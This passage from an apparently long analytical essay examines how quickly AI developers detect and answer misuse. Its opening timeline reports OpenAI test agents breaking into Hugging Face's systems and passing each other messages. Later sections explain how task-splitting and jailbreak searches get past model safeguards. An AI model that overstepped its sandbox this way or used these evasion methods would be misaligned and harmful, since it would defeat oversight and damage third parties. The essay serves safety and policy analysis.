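| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
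| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

If we count from 8 July, the agents took three days to get into Hugging Face (P = 3) and OpenAI took 11 days to notice (D = 11). OpenAI blocked the test one day after noticing and shut down the model six days after noticing, so its response time (R) was between one and six days. D + R was therefore 12 to 17 days, and OpenAI missed the three-day deadline by at least nine days.

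If the clock starts earlier, more of the failure lies in the response. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but people investigated it and let the run continue. Stopping the run that day might not have been enough. OpenAI did take the affected service offline on 5 July, but restarted the tests two days later, before the leaders handling the response understood that agents had been passing each other messages. Under Schwartau's rule, an alert that people misread doesn't count as a response, and neither does a pause that ends before they know what happened.

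Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that intruders moved through its systems over a weekend and that the company detected them early in the week of 13 July, so D was a few days at most. Its detection system used language models to sort real signals from the daily noise. Other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. Even so, the attacking agents had already obtained credentials and some internal data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking test.

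Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend may have delayed its response. Schwartau warned of this kind of delay, counting 64 hours between a Friday evening alert and a Monday morning response.

OpenAI already had a monitor that might have caught its agents, but did not run it on these tests. The monitor reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI calculates that the monitor's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that a severe alert is false. A pause at that deadline would have come more than 23 hours before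 the break-in.

This estimate may be too favourable. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour found in the incident, and a monitor tends to do well on the case its developers have studied. The estimate also depends on whether the people paged in July would have acted differently from those who let the run continue in June. The 30-minute rule is a sensible response to that uncertainty because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure.

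OpenAI also tested its auto-review system on the records. This system uses a second model to examine an agent's riskier actions before they run and can block them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Such a check might have stopped the agents without anyone having to respond to an alert.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

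### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed, then used AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, but not source code or model weights.

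Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and added, "We shut off their access the same day." That was too late to protect the messages and salary details, so P was shorter than D + R. A same-day response can take up to 24 hours, twice as long as the agents needed to get in. That would still have been fast enough to protect the weights in the earlier example, where a slow connection stretched the copying to 28 hours.

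Twelve hours also overstates the attackers' speed, because it leaves out their failed attempts. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software before it turned to outside tools. P was several days if measured from the first attempt, and the failed attempts gave Anthropic a chance to notice the search. An attacker who already knew about the weak outside software would not have given Anthropic that chance.

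### Harmful projects made of harmless-looking requests

Attacks are harder for reviewers to spot when no single request looks wrong. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Its operators had split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people made the main decisions.

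Anthropic and the targets' own security teams each had a chance to stop the attacks, but neither acted in time at the few organisations that the group got into. A developer that notices such a campaign can cut it off for every remaining target at once, which no single victim can do. An outsider who knows only the month of detection can't work out how long Anthropic took or how many break-ins a faster response would have prevented.

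Attackers can hide a harmful task by splitting it into requests that are harmful only in combination. Suppose someone who wants a remote job under a false identity asks a chatbot to draft a cover letter and suggest answers to interview questions. Thousands of honest applicants make the same requests, so a filter that checks one request at a time has no grounds to block them. A monitor that tracks the account might detect that the same person is applying under six names.

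In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for monitors that follow users over time. They needed questions that a safe model refuses, that a weak model without safeguards gets wrong, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. A language model wrote 4,800 candidates by making existing questions about dangerous subjects more harmful. Strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and a safety-trained model refused 1,227 of those. After removing questions that weak models could answer, the researchers had 50 biology questions left. They also made a set on cybersecurity.

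The biology questions were multiple choice, so a model could get some right by guessing. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all the rest. When a weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, the share rose to 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak in the comparison reached 18.7%. A developer who tested GPT-5 only against ordinary jailbreaks would have overestimated its protection against a user patient enough to split up the questions.

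Brown and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard 3, an open filter that judges one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split-up requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but real defenders rarely have such examples in advance.

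The monitor for whole accounts first scores every request in a user's history (10 to 400 requests in the tests) and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then reads those together and decides whether they form a harmful pattern. With the trained version of Llama Guard as the reader, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the monitor ranked a harmless case above a harmful one 14% of the time instead of 29%.

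The larger model's gain suggests that current models, which are far more capable than either one tested, would do better. The test was also hard in one respect, because its harmless users asked about sensitive science, while most real customers want help with spreadsheets and essays. But the users were simulated, and false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history. The method also has to link all of a person's requests to that person, so identity checks make monitoring more effective.

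An AUC doesn't show how soon a monitor flags an attacker. Two monitors could have the same AUC even if one flags an attacker at the tenth request and the other at the three-hundredth, when it may be too late. To judge whether detection comes in time, it would be more useful to report the share of attackers flagged before they had enough answers to finish the task.

Redwood's earlier calculation assumed reviewers had a 5% chance of picking out each dangerous exchange, which is optimistic for this kind of misuse. If a project needs 100 exchanges and each looks ordinary, the chance per exchange might be 0.5%. The chance of catching the user before the end would then fall from 99.4% to about 39%. Judging the exchanges together can recover some of that loss.

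### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alarms a day

If there are also 100 harmful conversations and the monitor catches 90 of them, the share of alarms that are real is

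90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would read about 112 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. At five minutes each, reviewing the false alarms alone would take 833 hours a day, a full day's work for 104 people.

A small shortage of reviewers quickly lengthens the response time. A hundred reviewers can read 9,600 conversations a day, which leaves at least 400 unread each day. After 30 days the backlog is 12,000, and a new alarm waits 30 hours for someone to read it. A developer who makes the monitor more sensitive to reduce D can therefore increase R by more than D falls. Following Kutscher's advice to treat minor alerts as critical would cause the same problem, unless software can do most of the sorting.

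A second automatic check can do some of the reviewing. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, reviewers get 100 false alarms and 81 real ones, which two people can read in a day, but the second check misses nine attacks that the first one caught. This calculation assumes that the same conversations don't fool both checks. If the second check clears only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 remain and the developer needs about 20 reviewers.

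False alarms also build up for each customer. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year has a 63% chance of setting off at least one, so a developer can't reasonably ban people for a single alarm. Waiting for three alarms before a ban reduces the honest customer's risk of being banned to about 8%, but it also gives an attacker more time. If the monitor catches 5% of an attacker's exchanges, the first alarm comes after 20 exchanges on average and the third after 60.

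How many false alarms a developer can accept depends partly on who they harm. OpenAI loses some research time when a false alert pauses one of its own experiments, but when a hosted model wrongly refuses a request, the customer is harmed, sometimes when they most need help. Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards against attackers blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. This delayed the responders, who switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

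Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Developers can reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance, as OpenAI does for its most sensitive cybersecurity help. If a company applies for that access only after an intruder is inside, R increases by the time the application takes.

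## Does a costlier attack mean less harm?

A developer may know how long a safeguard holds and how fast staff respond, but still not know whether to release the model. The time and money an attack takes matter only if they change what attackers do. Some attackers will give up when a model becomes harder to break, but others will spend the extra time and money or switch to a different model.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

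*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a red team's results to decide whether to release a model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a chatbot could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer must show that, with safeguards, the chatbot adds less than a chosen amount to the harm expected each year.

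The attackers in the example are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation leaves out experts and states, so the developer also has to argue that the chatbot would add little to what those groups can already do.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. Red team members then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered after each hour of work. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

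The next step is to estimate *uplift*. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* defines it as how far a response moves someone toward an outcome they could not otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. Clymer and colleagues express it as a difference between two risks. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage D, the yearly risk is

R = *a*D ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*

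Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The uplift is R with the safeguarded chatbot minus R with no chatbot.

In the formula, safeguards add time. Without them, a novice who gets Q useful answers a day needs *r*/Q days to get *r* answers. With them, the novice needs *r*/Q + E(*r*) days, where E(*r*) is the evasion time the red team measured. The novice makes the same progress more slowly, and some novices lose patience and give up.

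In the example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so 90 answers take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the same 90 answers take 75 days. To see the effect on risk, suppose novices make ten attempts a year and spend 60 days on each, and that every 30 days of work adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without a chatbot and 2 points with a chatbot that has no safeguards.

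| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1% | 0.10 | |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 4% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 1.6% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The safeguards remove 80% of the uplift. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the chatbot adds $60 million a year to expected damage instead of $300 million. The developer compares the $60 million with the threshold.

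If evasion took a day per answer, 90 answers would take 120 days, and the novice would do just as well without the chatbot. With uplift at zero, a stronger safeguard would achieve nothing more against this attacker. This suggests that a sensible standard is for evading the safeguards to take an attacker at least as much time as the answers save.

A universal jailbreak can fall far short of that bar, because the attacker only has to find it once. The AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to find one for the stronger of the two models they compared on biology. An attacker with the same skill would lose one working day out of 60, and the uplift would fall only from 0.30 to 0.29. But the developer in the example retrains its models on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If each patch forces the attacker to search for another seven hours, the attacker loses every second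 day to jailbreaking and the uplift falls to 0.10. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break can therefore offer almost no protection or a great deal, depending on how quickly the developer finds and patches each jailbreak.

### Which inputs are guesses

The calculation has seven inputs, and the red team supplies only the evasion time. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success, how long novices persist, and their chance of success without AI. Experts also use tests of what the model can do to help estimate the chance of success with an unprotected chatbot and the number of useful answers a day.

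An error in the number of attempts or in the damage changes the result by the same factor. If novices make 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the added damage in the example is $600 million instead of $60 million, even if the red team recorded its hours carefully. The 80% reduction doesn't depend on either number, so a developer can be more confident that safeguards remove most of the uplift than that the remaining uplift is below a threshold.

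*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrates how rough such estimates are. It splits risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage they do, and draws on a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available, their median estimates of expected yearly damage from worms rose by a factor of two to five, to tens of billions of dollars. A developer whose threshold lay within that range couldn't tell from the survey whether it had crossed that threshold.

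Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend pessimistic inputs, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. One advantage is that critics can see which guess they disagree with, whereas a developer who simply declares a safeguard adequate makes the same guesses without writing them down.

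### Keeping the estimate current

More people look for jailbreaks after a model's release, so the red team in the example keeps working. Its members search social media and black markets for new methods, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the chatbot.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make progress. In Schwartau's terms, P is three months and R is one month, which leaves two months to detect the jailbreak (D). In 2026 Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice that its agents had reached the internet during tests. Taking that long to notice a jailbreak would exceed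 the two-month limit.

They call the one-month limit arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such attacks as an open problem. They also assume in their simulation that the new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is doubtful if the jailbreak spreads on a public forum.

### How high the bar should be

FAR.AI's leaderboard rates a safeguard as strong if finding a universal jailbreak is expected to cost more than $5,000. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, helps show who could afford that. It sorts attackers who might steal a model's weights into five categories of "operational capacity" and defines five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the matching category.

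| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
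| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The comparison is loose, because RAND's categories describe theft and FAR.AI's prices cover only queries. Still, a $5,000 jailbreak is beyond an amateur's budget but within a single professional's. A novice with just under $30,000, as in the safety case, has more than five times the amount needed. "Strong" on the leaderboard therefore means strong compared with other models, and a model that could help a novice build a weapon may need much more protection. Timm and colleagues set only a minimum, and treat how much protection would be enough as a complex question that needs detailed risk modelling.

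A novice with money but without the skill to find a jailbreak can buy one from someone who has that skill. The developer in the safety case therefore offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. Black-market prices would be better evidence of what a novice has to pay than FAR.AI's figures.

The law gives developers little help in deciding how much time or money an attack should require. Developers can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Their misuse safeguards must also be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, but the code does not define "sufficiently" in hours or dollars.

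Developers' frameworks have been more specific about theft. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic designed its May 2025 ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Neither company set a minimum attack cost for jailbreaks.

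Safeguards should meet different standards for different kinds of harm. When the AI Security Institute studied fraud, it considered non-technical individuals, skilled individuals and organised groups, all of whom can do damage with modest means. For biological weapons, a safeguard that stops novices may remove most of the added risk if experts need little help from the model. Safeguards against theft of model weights should meet a higher standard than safeguards against jailbreaks, because a thief who has the weights no longer faces bans, filters or patches.

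### Attackers who try another model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects most attackers who are deterred by one company's safeguards to try several other companies' models. It expects some to settle for something less harmful or attract enough attention to get caught along the way. Those who continue need to break only one model that can do what they want, and can choose whichever is cheapest to attack.

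Timm and colleagues' random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 per universal jailbreak found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. If Anthropic made Claude ten times as expensive to break, an attacker for whom Grok was good enough would still pay about $58. If Grok's developer raised its cost tenfold, to $580, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay about $278. In biology, the search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so an attacker would not have found a cheap substitute among them.

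Switching also changes how a developer should calculate uplift. In the earlier example, suppose that a freely available model already gives novices a 3% chance of success, or 0.30 expected successes a year. Releasing the developer's chatbot without safeguards would add 0.10 successes a year. If safeguards cut the chance of success with the chatbot to 1.6%, novices would use the free model instead, and the chatbot would add nothing. The safeguards are worth having, but they prevent 0.10 successes a year rather than the 0.24 in the first calculation.

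Developers can also use this way of measuring uplift as an excuse. If several developers each compare their models with a weak rival, each can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, while the total risk stays at 0.30. A regulator concerned with total risk would have to set a minimum standard for all of them. FAR.AI's proposed standard would do this for hosted models, since it requires only defences that some developers already use, but it would not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

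### The adaptation buffer

The AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards on the best models can't permanently keep a capability from attackers. As algorithms and computing improve, it becomes cheaper to build a model with any given ability, and harder to ensure that everyone who builds one protects it. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which attackers get cheap access. The Institute calls this delay an *adaptation buffer*, which runs from when defenders know of or expect a capability until attackers can make practical use of it. In the meantime, defenders can use the capability themselves, governments can strengthen the rules, and society can become harder to damage.

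The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on an index of general ability. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

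Anyone who wanted to prepare for open-weight models as capable as Fable 5.1 had 64 days from its release. The 93-day lag is the age of the best open-weight model's abilities, and it will grow until a better open-weight model appears. Neither figure shows how long defenders have before an open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with 368.

Defenders may get more time than Raschka's figures suggest, because developers often have a capability before they release it and can share it with selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a model that lags on average can still have the one skill an attacker needs. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking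 tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed model it matched. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In April, Anthropic's researchers had spent under $2,000 to produce a difficult Linux exploit with Mythos Preview. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but by October an attacker could get this kind of help without getting past Anthropic's safeguards.

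Running the best open-weight models privately is still difficult. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it has 64 or more specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top one, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent access to a larger model instead, but the hosting company can then keep records and close accounts. The buffer may therefore last longer for a lone attacker who wants privacy than for a well-funded group.

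The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that it could reach nine months because of limits on Chinese companies' access to chips and on their ability to train models on the output of American ones. A developer can't count on this, since the lag in cyber ability shrank over the year before.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the work defenders have to do. Two months is plenty of time for a company to install an existing patch, but far too little to replace old control systems at thousands of water utilities or to develop and stockpile a vaccine. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, such preparations reduce the damage D or an attempt's chance of success, so they also protect against attackers who use a different model. The buffer saves lives or money only if defenders use it for this kind of work.

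### When a tenfold reduction is not enough

A safeguard that discourages nine attackers out of ten would be a great success against credit-card fraud. If each fraud attempt costs $100 on average and the safeguard cuts attempts from 100,000 a year to 10,000, yearly losses fall from $10 million to $1 million. Banks refund most of the victims, and the developer can improve the safeguard after studying the cases it missed.

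Suppose 20 groups a year try to start a pandemic with a model's help, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success would kill a million people.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 2 |
| Expected deaths a year | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten years | 87% | 18% |

The safeguards prevent a great deal of expected harm, but they still leave nearly a one-in-five chance of a million deaths within a decade. If a regulator accepted at most 100 expected deaths a year, the developer would need to reduce the risk by another factor of 200.

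Developers also can't learn from experience in the same way. If there are two attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the average wait for a success is 50 years. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the estimates were right, and the first clear evidence that they were wrong might be a disaster.

A tenfold fall in attempts may reduce harm by less than tenfold, because the attackers who give up first are probably the least capable. Suppose 18 of the 20 groups are novices with a 0.2% chance of success each, and the other two are skilled groups with an 8.2% chance each. Together they still give 0.20 expected successes a year. If the safeguards deter all 18 novice groups and neither of the skilled ones, attempts fall by 90% but expected deaths fall by only 18%, from 200,000 to 164,000. A developer who counted attempts would overestimate the reduction in harm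 by a factor of five.

The same problem affects the deterrence inequality, pV > C + qL. An attacker who wants mass death may value success (V) so highly that no practical increase in attack cost (C) would deter them. To stop that attacker, the safeguard has to make success impossible with the money and skill they have, or alert someone in time.

### What would count as enough

Supporters of the cost-and-time view reply that no useful technology has zero risk. A biology library also helps a few dangerous readers, and in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, the risk is above zero even without a chatbot. A society that refused any increase in risk would also lose the medicines, software repairs and other benefits a model might bring, some of which could reduce that same risk. If the model in the pandemic example also prevented 30,000 deaths a year through medical research, releasing it would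 save a net 10,000 lives a year despite the 20,000 expected deaths from misuse.

This is a good reply to a demand for zero risk, but it leaves out restricted release. Suppose the developer withheld the dangerous biology skills from the public and offered them only to vetted researchers, as Redwood proposed. If that kept 90% of the medical benefit and cut expected deaths from misuse to 200, it would save a net 26,800 lives a year. The developer should therefore compare an open release with the best restricted one as well as with no release. Averaging also makes a steady benefit and a small chance of catastrophe interchangeable, though many people would give up a great deal to avoid the catastrophe.

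On the cost-and-time view, a release is acceptable if a cautious estimate of the added harm stays below a preset limit and the developer can correct a failure before the harm exceeds that limit. For irreversible harm, the limit has to be very low. Knowing that an expert red team needs seven hours to break the safeguards, or that a jailbreak costs $5,000, would not be enough by itself to justify a release.

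Supporters of guarantees would accept a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or a control that keeps the ability out of attackers' reach under assumptions that others can check. Even showing that a model lacks an ability depends partly on testing, and a test may miss an ability that a skilled user could bring out. For an open-weight model, the developer also has to consider what people could train it to do after downloading it.

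Measurement sceptics would not accept an expected-harm figure that depends on guesses about how many people want to start a pandemic. They could accept a release if its expected harm stays below the limit even when every guess is as pessimistic as the experts consider plausible. They could also accept a rule based on something countable, such as Redwood's limit on open FBI investigations into weapons attempts. Such a rule has to count attempts because a successful attack would do too much harm to wait for one.
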